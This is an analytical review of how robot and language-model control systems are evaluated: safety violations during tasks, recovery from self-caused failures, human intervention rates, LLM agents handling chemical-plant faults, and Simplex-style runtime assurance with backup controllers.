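The six safest of the nine models tested were within three points of each other in the share of attempts free of violations, a difference within sampling error. Xiaomi's model ranked sixth on this measure, with 50.1%, but had the highest success rate, 81.9%. It also led by seven points in the share of attempts that succeeded without a violation. GigaWorld's model ranked second on safety, with 52.0%, but more than half of its violation-free attempts failed.

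The timing of safety checks also matters. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models that plan household tasks in simulation. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, a check at the end finds nothing wrong. The benchmark therefore links each safety condition to a risky step and checks it before or after that step. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8% of tasks and 42.5% safely. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a success rate alone can miss many safety violations.

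### One score or several

Safe success is already a merged score, and it treats an unsafe success the same as a failure. Evaluators could instead subtract a different penalty, w, for each unsafe success. The two policies in the example above would then score 90 − 18w and 80 − 2w. These are equal when w is 0.625, and the second policy scores higher with any larger penalty. Safe success sets w to 1, which may be too harsh for nudging a salt shaker and far too lenient for crushing a finger.

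One argument for combining safety and task performance into a single score is that somebody has to choose between the policies, and a formula makes the trade-off explicit. Another is that a safety measure alone can make a system that does very little look good. Lu and colleagues report the share of safety conditions that a model meets, counting only those its own actions trigger, so a model that rarely reaches a risky step has few chances to fail. One version of Qwen2.5-VL, told exactly which hazards to avoid, met 100% of the conditions that applied before a risky step but completed fewer than 2% of the tasks.

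Training also needs a single number to improve, so the usual way to solve the constrained problem is to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is the penalty weight on violations. Training raises λ while the average cost E[C] is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft goal, so nothing enforces the limit while the robot is working. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that such penalties often leave some violations or make the robot overcautious. Its alternative pursues reward only where the robot can stay safe and switches to recovery near unsafe states. Compared with SafeVLA, it cut cumulative cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

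The main argument against merging safety and success into one score is that very different systems can score the same. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to list the risks before planning, its safe success rate stayed at 33.8%, but its overall success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. Unsafe successes therefore dropped from 47.5% of tasks to 20.0%, a change that would matter to a household worried about fires but that the safe success rate doesn't reflect.

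Safe success also doesn't count violations in failed attempts. Untrained π0.5 collided in three-quarters of its attempts at Cui and colleagues' tasks and succeeded in 0.7%, yet it ranks above an arm that never moves on this measure.

Evaluators should therefore publish the four outcomes and the severity of violations, even if they also use a merged score to rank systems. Readers need the separate figures to calculate a score with their own penalty, because they can't recover those figures from a merged score.

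### Where the limits come from

Fan and colleagues took their force limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The specification sets maximum forces and pressures for contact with different regions of the body, but Fan and colleagues set no pressure limit. Pressure matters because the same force does more harm through a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over ten square centimetres, but 200 through an edge of half a square centimetre.

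The specification generally allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained pressing. Most of the force violations in LIBERO were brief, so 200 newtons may be a strict limit for them. But the specification's limits are meant for contact with people, and these scenes contained no people. A wine glass breaks under far less force than a cupboard door can take. Fan and colleagues call their limits proxies for this reason.

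The choice of force limit greatly affects how many successes count as unsafe. With the 200-newton limit, an average of 46% of successes in the kitchens were unsafe. That figure would be 71% at 100 newtons and 26% at 500 newtons. Rankings were steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the original rankings under moderate changes to the limits. But a third of those comparisons involved changes that affected no score, and without them the correlation was 0.75.

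Some limits may not suit the task. In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every model broke a limit. Either the task as set is almost impossible to do safely, or the limit is wrong for it. Fan and colleagues drop a limit when the task plainly requires crossing it, as when a robot has to tilt a wine bottle to put it in a rack. But they drop it for the whole episode, so they can miss a violation at another stage.

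### Who labels violations

A physics engine can detect contact automatically, but someone must decide which contacts count as violations. Cui and colleagues wrote these rules into each task, and people screened the training demonstrations for violations. For household hazards, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose safety principles and write the conditions to check. People removed unsuitable principles and ran a reference plan for each task in the simulator to confirm that it avoided the hazards. A successful run shows that the listed conditions can be met, but the list may still omit hazards.

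*ShieldVLA* uses a vision-language model's safety scores in training instead of human labels. This makes labelling cheaper, but the model may overlook hazards. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a task's risks before planning it, the model named only 53% of the risks on their list. Evaluators who rely on a model's labels should have people check a random sample, including episodes the model labelled safe.

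### Why simulated forces may be wrong

A force limit is useful only to the extent that force is measured accurately. Suppose a part of the arm with an effective mass of two kilograms hits a shelf at half a metre a second and stops. The average force is 500 newtons if it stops in 2 milliseconds, but 50 newtons if it stops in 20. The same impact could therefore be well above or below a 200-newton limit, depending on how stiff the surfaces are.

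In a simulator, the stopping time also depends on the contact settings and the length of each time step. Fan and colleagues warn that their physics engine, MuJoCo, calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts and makes the forces depend partly on the software. Cui and colleagues say their simulator only approximates friction and soft-body deformation, both of which matter when a gripper presses on a hand. Their collision test is less affected than their grip-force test because it depends only on whether two surfaces touched.

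One partial check is to ignore the shortest force peaks. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two control steps (100 milliseconds), 64% of the violations in LIBERO and 30% of those in the kitchens disappeared. Depending on the model, 26% to 46% of successes in the kitchens were still unsafe, so brief force peaks can't explain most of the gap between success and safety. But this filter would also discard a real blow that lasted 10 milliseconds.

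Tests on real robots avoid the simulator's errors, but safety violations are harder to measure. A force sensor in the wrist doesn't register a blow to the elbow, and tracking every nearby object takes extra cameras or markers. Fan and colleagues ran a small trial on a real SO-101 arm and labelled two kinds of violation from video. Four of the arm's 26 successes were unsafe (95% interval about 6% to 34%), so the trial confirms that unsafe successes occur outside simulation but gives only a rough idea of how often. It also can't validate the simulated forces, because the video labels recorded only whether a violation occurred.

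## Whether robots recover from their own failures

Cui and colleagues' safety benchmark stops the arm at its first violation. Ordinary benchmarks let the arm continue after a mistake but record only whether it succeeds. A 97.6% success rate could come from a model that makes no mistakes in its successful attempts, or from one that fumbles in 10% of all attempts and recovers from about three-quarters of those fumbles. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery separately by starting each test from a failure.

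### Failures saved from earlier runs

Six models attempted the 130 LIBERO tasks in simulation, and Liu and colleagues saved states in which the runs had gone wrong. The models caused every failure themselves, since nobody disturbed the scenes. A vision-language model located each failure in a video of the run and suggested a correction, and four experienced robot operators checked its labels. This produced 2,178 test states. The model under test has to finish the original task from each state, where the robot may, for example, have just knocked a bowl out of place.

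A state counts as a recoverable failure if the robot's own action caused it, the task is unfinished, the current plan would not finish the task, and some other sequence of actions would. Nudging a plate by a millimetre is not a failure under this definition, because the plan still works. Knocking the plate out of the arm's reach is a failure, but not a recoverable one, because no sequence of actions would then finish the task.

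The last condition is the hardest to verify. Human operators completed tasks by remote control from 413 failure states, but Liu and colleagues used those states for training and left them out of the test. We have only the reviewers' judgement that the states in the test are recoverable. The models probably have enough time, since they get 26 seconds and the human recoveries took just under 10 on average.

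### From retrying to clearing the way

Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four levels by what the robot has to do to recover. At level 1 it only has to retry, as when the gripper misses a bowl that hasn't moved. At level 2 the object has shifted or turned, so the arm needs a different grasp or approach. At level 3 the robot must put an object back into a usable position before it can resume the task. At level 4 it must first move another object out of the way, such as a bowl that blocks the path to a wine bottle.

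The main measure is the recovery success rate, the share of trials from failure states in which the model completes the original task. These are simple averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Model | Level 1: retry | Level 2: adapt | Level 3: restore an object | Level 4: clear an obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
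| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

Even the best model fails in about half of the states where it only needs to try again. In LIBERO-100, the largest group of tasks, no model cleared an obstruction and finished the task. Within single groups, recovery rates fall less regularly from level to level. On LIBERO-Spatial, for example, GR00T recovered from 7.4% of level 1 failures and 13.2% of level 2 failures.

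The ranking of the top two models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, is doubtful. Their published results are identical to one decimal place in seven of the benchmark's 16 combinations of task group and level. Two different models are unlikely to agree that often by chance, so one row of the results table may contain copying errors.

### What the fall from 97.6% to 15.6% includes

OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of LIBERO-Spatial attempts from normal starting positions but only 15.6% from failure states. For GR00T, the figures were 92.0% and 5.7%. With gaps this large, the models almost certainly recover badly, but the two tests also differ in ways other than whether the robot starts from a failure.

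The evaluators run ten trials from each failure state. In every trial they shift the loose objects by up to two centimetres, and in five of the ten they start the arm with its gripper fully closed, which is unusual in normal LIBERO runs. A model that never learned to open the gripper first would fail those five trials even if it could recover from the original failure. The 15.6% figure averages over both gripper positions, so it doesn't show how much of the decline in performance comes from the closed gripper.

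The definition of failure also makes the test harder than everyday use. The third condition of the formal definition is that the model that caused the failure would not have reached the goal from that point. The test therefore excludes mistakes that the model would have corrected by itself.

Finally, the test pools failures from six models and from retrained versions. This makes it a fair way to compare models, because they all face the same states, but it doesn't predict any one model's recovery rate in use. Suppose a model recovers from 60% of missed grasps and 5% of obstructions. It would score 32.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but if 90% of its own failures were missed grasps, it would recover from 54.5% of its failures in use. π0-FAST was not among the six models that supplied the original failures.

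### Two measures that can reward bad models

Liu and colleagues also report recovery degradation, the share of a model's performance that disappears after a failure:

RD = 1 − M_post / M_pre

M_pre and M_post are the success rates before and after the failure. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to both to avoid dividing by zero.) Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Task group | Success before failure | Success after failure | Degradation, recomputed | Degradation, as published |
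|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 15.0% | 6.7% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 38.3% | 5.0% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 35.5% | 4.0% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| LIBERO-100 | 26.2% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

The published figures for LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal appear to be swapped. This error is small. A more serious problem is that measuring degradation as a ratio can make a nearly useless model look better than a capable one. A model that falls from 4% to 2% has a degradation of 50%, while one that falls from 90% to 40% has 56%. LIBERO-Spatial has the lowest degradation in the table largely because its initial success rate was only 15%. Readers also can't combine these figures with the recovery success rates, because the two measures must use different starting states. OpenVLA-OFT alone recovered in 19.3% of LIBERO-100 trials, which would be impossible if the six models averaged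 0.3% on the same states.

Recovery consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's recovery rates across tasks. A model that never recovers has a standard deviation of zero, so its consistency is 1. A model that recovers 40% of the time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half scores only 0.8.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and advise reading consistency together with the recovery success rate. But in the main text they treat the high consistency scores of Cosmos-Predict2-Policy (0.88) and Wan2-Policy (0.87) as a sign of more stable recovery, and suggest that these models benefit from learning to predict how actions change a scene. The same two models have the lowest average recovery rates at levels 1 to 3, and rates near zero can't vary much. If the mean is m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.5 for a mean of 50%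 and 0.3 for a mean of 10%. Frequent failure alone could therefore explain the high consistency. The average recovery rate on a model's worst tenth of tasks would be a better measure of reliability, because it rises only when the model recovers more often.

### Training on recoveries

Operators recorded 3,184 successful recoveries, and Liu and colleagues retrained two models on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations. The recoveries made up 40% of the mixture by length.

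| Model | Recovery, original | Recovery, retrained | Normal success, original | Normal success, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The published average for the original OpenVLA-OFT is 20.8%, but its four task-group results average 23.0%, so retraining added 2.4 points, not 4.6.

Recovery training barely changed success from normal starting positions. Liu and colleagues infer that training a model to act from a failed state doesn't teach it to respond to its own failures as they happen. That may be right, but OpenVLA-OFT failed only 2.9% of attempts from normal positions, so it had little room to improve. The retraining also froze the part of each model that processes images, which may have made it harder for the models to learn what a failure looks like.

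When the models also received earlier images, recovery rose to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 18.9% for GR00T. The paper presents these results as gains over the original models, but according to its appendix, these versions were also trained on the recovery demonstrations. Compared with the retrained models in the table, adding earlier images raised the recovery rate by 1.4 points for OpenVLA-OFT and lowered it by 2.3 points for GR00T.

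In Liu and colleagues' test, recovery fell in all four task groups as the number of actions the arm executed per image rose from 4 (0.2 seconds of movement) to 32 (1.6 seconds). This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results on the execution horizon. However, Liu and colleagues report that every prediction was eight actions long and that only the number executed changed, and an arm can't execute 32 actions from a prediction of eight. If the longer settings used separately trained models, differences in training could account for part of the decline.

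### Failures that each model makes for itself

A test on a physical robot avoids the pooling problem because each model's failures arise from its own attempts. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) gave each of four models 20 trials at each of four tasks on the inexpensive SO-101 arm, for a total of 320 trials. The tasks were moving a pen, inserting a pen into a holder, sorting blocks by colour and packing snacks into a box. They counted a recovery opportunity whenever something went wrong and the model had a chance to correct it.

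| Model | Successful trials | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 | 3.2% |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 | 30.8% |

These rates show how often each model repairs the failures it causes in use, but they don't reliably show which model is better at repairing a given failure. Of Wall-X's 39 opportunities, 16 came from colour sorting, where it never succeeded, while π0.5 had eight there. Comparing the models on a single task removes some of this difference. In snack packing, π0.5 recovered 6 times out of 12 and Wall-X 5 out of 17, while the other two models never recovered in 33 opportunities. These samples are small, and even with all four tasks combined, the 95% interval for π0.5 runs from about 17% to 50%.

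The recovery rates also depend on what counts as an opportunity to recover. π0.5 failed 18 colour-sorting trials, but Yu and Qiu recorded only eight opportunities in that task. If every failed trial counted as one unrecovered failure, π0.5's overall rate would be 8 out of 43, or 19%, and Wall-X's would be 8 out of 47, or 17%. Most of the gap between them would disappear. Evaluators should therefore decide what counts as a failure before the test begins.

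### The same task with and without a failure

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPER*, ran household tasks in pairs. In one version something goes wrong at a set point: an object slips from the gripper, say, or a cupboard opens only partway. The other version has the same scene and the same goal but no such failure. Vision-language models chose each step, such as "pick up the cup", and a rule-based program carried it out identically for all of them. There were 180 pairs, and each model attempted them three times. Five of the ten models show the pattern:

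| Model | Success without the failure | Success with the failure | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 59.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41.9% | 32.4% | 45.1% |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 11.7% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| RynnBrain11-9B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

The difference between the first two columns shows how much the failure lowered each model's score. GPT-6 Astra lost the most, 13 points. Molmo2-ER-4B lost the fewest, two, but it scored less than 12 without the failure. It makes more sense to compare it with RynnBrain11-9B, which did equally well without the failure and lost almost half its successes with it.

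GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate is higher than its success rate on the tasks with failures because the recovery rate counts only runs in which the failure occurred. The failure occurs only if the model reaches a set point, so the recovery rate excludes runs that went wrong earlier. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from 70.8% and 72.8% that the failure lowered performance by only two points.

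A paired test works well for checking whether a change to a system improves recovery, because the failures stay the same. To estimate how often a robot will need rescuing, a factory needs a count like Yu and Qiu's, made on its own tasks. Wei and colleagues chose which failures to introduce and how often, and real failures may occur in different proportions. Their rule-based program also never has difficulty grasping objects, so the test shows whether a model selects the action of picking up the dropped cup, but not whether a real arm could do it.

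### Noticing that something went wrong

To recover from a failure, a robot must detect it, diagnose what repair it needs and carry out that repair. Many robots don't detect the failure. In one of the *LIBERO-Recover* videos, the gripper misses a black bowl and then moves to the plate empty. Yu and Qiu found that ACT similarly carried on as if an earlier step had worked in 52 of its 53 failed trials, and π0.5 did so in 16 of its 35.

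To test how much detecting failures helps, Wei and colleagues told their models after each step whether it had worked. This raised success across the full benchmark of 870 tasks by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. Telling the models the true state of every visible object, instead of whether the step had worked, raised success by only 2 to 4 points.

In *DiMuRe*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured detection and repair separately. They disturbed a simulated arm in 801 runs, for example by moving the target or making the object slip. In 161 of these runs, saved data independently showed when a fault had occurred. Their system responded to 126 of the 161 faults (78%) and went on to complete the task in 94 of those 126 runs (75%). It did not respond to 35 faults and responded to another 32 without completing the task, so both stages had similar room for improvement, which an overall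 recovery rate would not show.

### How long recovery takes

*LIBERO-Recover* treats a two-second recovery and a 25-second one as equally good, but the difference matters on a production line. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) measures recovery time from the fault to the end of the robot's corrective movement. *MTTR-A* (2025), which deals with software agents, splits recovery time into detection, decision and execution. If a robot drops an item, takes 40 seconds to notice, 5 to choose a response and 15 to pick the item up, it has been out of action for a minute, but a measurement that starts at detection would give 20 seconds.

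Engineers combine the frequency of failures with the time they take to repair in a measure called availability, the share of time that a system is working:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, here the working time from one repair to the next failure. MTTR is the mean time to repair. A robot that fails after every hour of work and recovers in two minutes has an availability, or share of time spent working, of 60/62, or 96.8%. One that fails every two hours but takes 20 minutes to recover has an availability of 120/140, or 85.7%. Over a full day, the first robot stops about 23 times and loses 46 minutes, while the second stops about 10 times and loses nearly three and a half hours.

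Availability ignores the cost of each stop, however. If every failure ruins an item, 23 short stops could be worse than 10 long ones.

A more capable recovery method may also be much slower. When Yi and colleagues' system reused parts of the robot's program or applied prepared skills, recovery took an average of 1.8 seconds per run, and the robot completed 77.7% of the disturbed tasks. When a language model also wrote new code for the remaining cases, success rose to 81.9%, but the 180 runs that reached this stage spent an average of 63 seconds in it. That is more than three hours in total, or about five and a half minutes for each of the 34 additional successes. This version also allowed the robot more movements, which may explain some of the improvement. The extra time may be worthwhile if the alternative is waiting for a technician.

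### Recovery with and without a person

An average repair time can hide the difference between failures a robot fixes itself and failures that need a person. Suppose a robot fails after every hour of work. It fixes nine failures in ten by itself in 30 seconds and waits 20 minutes for a person to fix the tenth. The mean repair time is 2.45 minutes, and availability is 96.1%. If the robot's own repairs took only 5 seconds, availability would rise to 96.7%. Halving the share of failures that need a person would raise it to 97.6% and also halve the number of calls for help. Evaluators should therefore report the number and duration of recoveries separately for those with and without human help.

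One measure of human help is the intervention rate, which *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines as the average share of time steps in which the robot has stopped or asked for help. This rate depends on how readily the robot asks, and a cautious robot may ask often but break very little, so the review recommends reporting the failure detector's settings too.

The amount of help also matters. In *Cortex 2.0* (2026), evaluators step in after a dangerous collision, when the robot keeps repeating itself without progress, or when it has changed the scene so much that it can't recover. They give only as much help as the robot needs to resume from its last recoverable state. Resetting the whole task would let it start again from an easier state than the one it had reached.

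*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of episodes in which a person takes over. The system monitors a robot, tries learned recoveries and asks for a human demonstration when these fail, then trains on the results. As the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, human takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round to none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true rate in the fourth round could still be as high as 35%. The counting rules probably inflate the first-round figure, because after two takeovers in a row a person performs the whole next attempt, which also counts as a takeover. In a later session with four robots, people were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time, which better indicates how much work people still had to do.

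With the learned recoveries turned on, success across four real tasks rose from 62 to 70 of 80 trials. Success rose on every task, but the overall difference of eight trials could be due to chance.

The size of a drop in the intervention rate can also be misleading. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate dropped by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method, but ARMADA started with a higher rate.

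Measuring the average time between interventions penalises fast robots. Tommoro Robotics (2026), in *Habilis-β*, ran its model continuously for an hour at a time and divided the time by the number of interventions. In simulation, training the robot to move faster raised its output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour, but the average time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39. The faster version completed about six tasks per intervention and the slower one about five, so the faster one needed slightly less help for the same amount of work. These interventions were automatic resets in the simulator, but at the same rate in a warehouse, a person would have to step in every 39 seconds on average.

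## Language-model agents that handle faults in a chemical process

A chemical reactor that loses its cooling keeps heating up while the control system computes a response, so even a correct response can come too late. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, measured correctness, safety, recovery and delay in one experiment where language models responded to faults in two simulated plants. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) had already used such a system to handle a clogged pipe in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*.

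### A mixing module and a reactor

The mixing module fills three tanks and then empties them into a fourth in a fixed order. Its valves are either open or shut, and it has a bypass pump as an alternative to the main one. The language model chooses the next step in the sequence and which devices to switch on. The faults are a failed pump, a weakened pump, a clogged pipe, a leak and a faulty sensor.

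The other plant is a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals react as they flow through. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling jacket removes. Ordinary automatic controllers hold the inflow, liquid level and temperature at target values called setpoints. The language model leaves these controllers running and changes only the setpoints. The faults are fouling (which makes the cooling less effective), a weakened outlet pump and a cooling valve stuck almost shut.

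With fouling, the temperature can keep rising even at full cooling. A good response is to reduce the inflow, so that the reaction produces less heat. The reactor then runs stably but makes less product. This counts as a success, so the success rate doesn't measure lost production.

### How a plan is made and checked

Vyas and colleagues divide an operator's work among six programs, which they call agents. Language models do the main work in two of them, planning and action:

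1. The monitoring agent compares sensor readings with normal operation and reports a fault.
2. The planning agent chooses a state that the plant should move to.
3. The action agent chooses the device commands or setpoints that should get it there.
4. The simulation agent tries these actions on a model of the faulty plant.
5. The validation agent applies fixed rules to the result, such as whether the plant stayed within its limits.
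6. If the plan fails, the reprompting agent tells the language model what was wrong and asks for another.

The planning and action agents use a database of the plant's equipment, connections and limits. The plant carries out a plan only after the plan passes the check. If no plan passes in the time allowed, a separate safety system takes over and follows a fixed procedure.

This check is only as accurate as its model of the plant, and it can't test a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. In the experiment the plant was a simulation, so the check probably had a more accurate model than would be available for a real factory. The language models also didn't have to work out which part had failed, because the monitoring agent told them.

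### Results by model and fault

A run succeeds if the plant reaches a stable end state with no safety violation and within the retry limit, which was five for the reactor. If the fixed safety procedure has to take over, the run counts as a failure even if the plant stays safe. Each model had ten runs per fault:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successes | Mean time | GPT-4o-mini: successes | Mean time |
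|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump | 10 | 35.5 s | 10 | 38.6 s |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 34.0 s | 5 | 33.2 s |
| Mixing: clogged pipe | 10 | 33.7 s | 10 | 50.5 s |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 30.7 s | 6 | 42.4 s |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 32.2 s | 10 | 45.0 s |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 | 50.5 s | 9 | 42.7 s |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 51.1 s | 10 | 36.8 s |
| Reactor: stuck cooling valve | 10 | 54.0 s | 4 | 50.5 s |

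GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 64. The published totals for the mixing module are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60. Each total includes ten more runs than the five faults account for, probably the fault-free trials that each model completed first.

Both are small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so their failures are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform, but the kinds of error are still informative. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device it needed but often switched on the main pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it planned detours through the bypass when the normal route still worked. It never left out a necessary device in the mixing module, so it would have scored perfectly there on a test that checked only for omissions.

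Vyas and colleagues also report a "recovery rate", the share of runs that succeeded among those needing at least one retry. This is narrower than the recovery rate used for robots, so "correction rate" is a clearer name. GPT-4o-mini's correction rate in the mixing module was 80%. With nine failures, that implies about 45 runs needed a retry, nearly every run with a fault. GPT-4.1-mini needed no retries. Both models scored ten out of ten on the clogged pipe, but GPT-4o-mini took 17 seconds longer on average.

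Retries did not help when the model kept making the same kind of mistake. For example, GPT-4o-mini's correction rate was zero with the stuck cooling valve. At least one of the reactor's correction rates is wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's published rate for fouling is 43%, which fits three corrected runs out of seven. That would leave four failures, but the table shows only two.

The paper reports usage in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A run of the mixing module used about 56,000 tokens with GPT-4.1-mini and 59,000 with GPT-4o-mini. The action agent used about 14,000 tokens per reactor run, where the system usually needed only one decision instead of one at every step.

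Failed runs in the mixing module used only about 43,000 tokens, probably because they ended early. This may also explain why GPT-4o-mini's shortest mean time in that module, 33.2 seconds, came with its lowest success rate. Evaluators should therefore report the time and token use of successful runs separately.

### What ten runs can establish

Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the calculation for tests without failures. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the fouling results don't show which model is better.

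Some of the larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one for the stuck cooling valve (ten against four) would arise about once in 90 comparisons. A gap as large as the one for the weakened pump in the mixing module (ten against five) would arise about once in 30, and one as large as that for the faulty sensor (ten against six) about once in 11. With eight faults to compare, one gap of ten against six would not be surprising.

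GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 mixing-module runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 6%, but only for an equal mix of these five faults. Repeating each fault ten times mainly tests whether the model responds consistently, and doesn't show whether it could handle a leak twice as large.

### A time limit for each fault

If nobody acts, a fault becomes dangerous after a certain time, which process engineers call the process safety time. A response is fast enough only if:

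detection time + decision time + actuation time < process safety time

Suppose a fault becomes dangerous after 60 seconds. The system takes 5 seconds to detect it and 25 to produce and check a plan, and the valves take 10 seconds to move, for a total of 40 seconds, which is fast enough. If the check rejects the first plan and a second one takes another 25 seconds, the total rises to 65 seconds, which is too late. A test that counts retries but not seconds could still record this run as a successful recovery, especially if the simulated plant pauses while the model computes.

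The time limit in this example allows only one attempt. Suppose each plan has a 70% chance of passing the check, independently of the others. With up to five retries, 99.9% of runs would end with an approved plan, but only 70% would have one within the limit.

If the safety system takes 15 seconds to make the plant safe, it has to start within 45 seconds of the fault. In the example, the check rejects the first plan after 30 seconds and a second would be ready after 55, so the agent should hand over to the safety system without waiting for the second plan. A limit of five retries can't ensure this, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the fault develops.

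Vyas and colleagues consider the response times they measured acceptable for slowly changing processes but not for systems that must respond within milliseconds. However, their results don't include a deadline for each fault, and the mean times don't show how many responses would have been late.

A faster language model would remove only part of the delay. A single planning or action call took about two to four seconds, and database queries, simulation and checks took up much of the rest. The mixing module's times also cover several decisions per run, so they don't measure how quickly the system first responded to the fault. Evaluations should record the time to first response for every run, and the share of runs that exceed the limit.

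### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can use a controller they can't fully verify by keeping a simpler, verified one ready to take over. This design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a design for process-control systems that need high assurance. A monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still keep the plant safe, and switches to that controller before it loses that ability. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance.

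*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the main controller was a human. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter, which dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C, its temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a second, and the backup controller needs 20 seconds to stop the rise. The temperature could climb 10 °C in that time, so the monitor has to switch by 90 °C. If it checks every two seconds, it needs another 1 °C of margin and should switch at 89 °C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes setting the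 margin this way, from the fastest possible change and the time between checks. A reaction that heats faster as it gets hotter would need a larger margin.

A Simplex monitor responds to the state of the plant, whereas the system Vyas and colleagues tested on the reactor stopped after a set number of retries. A slow language model need not be dangerous with a Simplex monitor, because only the monitor and the backup have to meet the safety deadline. The language model's delay affects how often the plant switches to the backup and loses production.

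*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops them also removes the protection. The backup must normally be verified in advance, too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this verification, so a system can use a backup that works well but is hard to prove safe.

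### Measuring takeovers

Four measures show how well such an arrangement works:

- **Missed takeovers:** the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor fails to switch in time.
- **Needless takeovers:** the number per hour of normal operation in which the main controller would have stayed safe.
- **Switching time:** the time from the moment a takeover becomes necessary until the backup's commands take effect.
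- **Safety after the switch:** how often, and by how much, the system still crosses a limit once the backup is in control.

Needless takeovers are hard to count because nobody can see what the main controller would have done otherwise. In a simulation, evaluators can rerun the same situation without the takeover. For the F-16 system, engineers asked how much later it could have acted and still just missed the ground. They treated a takeover as justified if that delay was less than 1.5 seconds, a figure based on when test pilots felt they had to pull up. One pilot told researchers that a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

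Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They injected faults into the main controller and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's movement. These are totals for three backup arrangements on three circular paths:

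| Prediction | Takeovers | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms ahead | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 250 ms ahead | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 500 ms ahead | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 750 ms ahead | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

When the monitor predicted only a short time ahead, it often switched to the backup too late to keep the robot within its limit. A count of takeovers alone would not have shown this. Predicting 50 milliseconds ahead had been enough in all 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, but the real robot behaved differently from those equations, so the proof did not apply to it.

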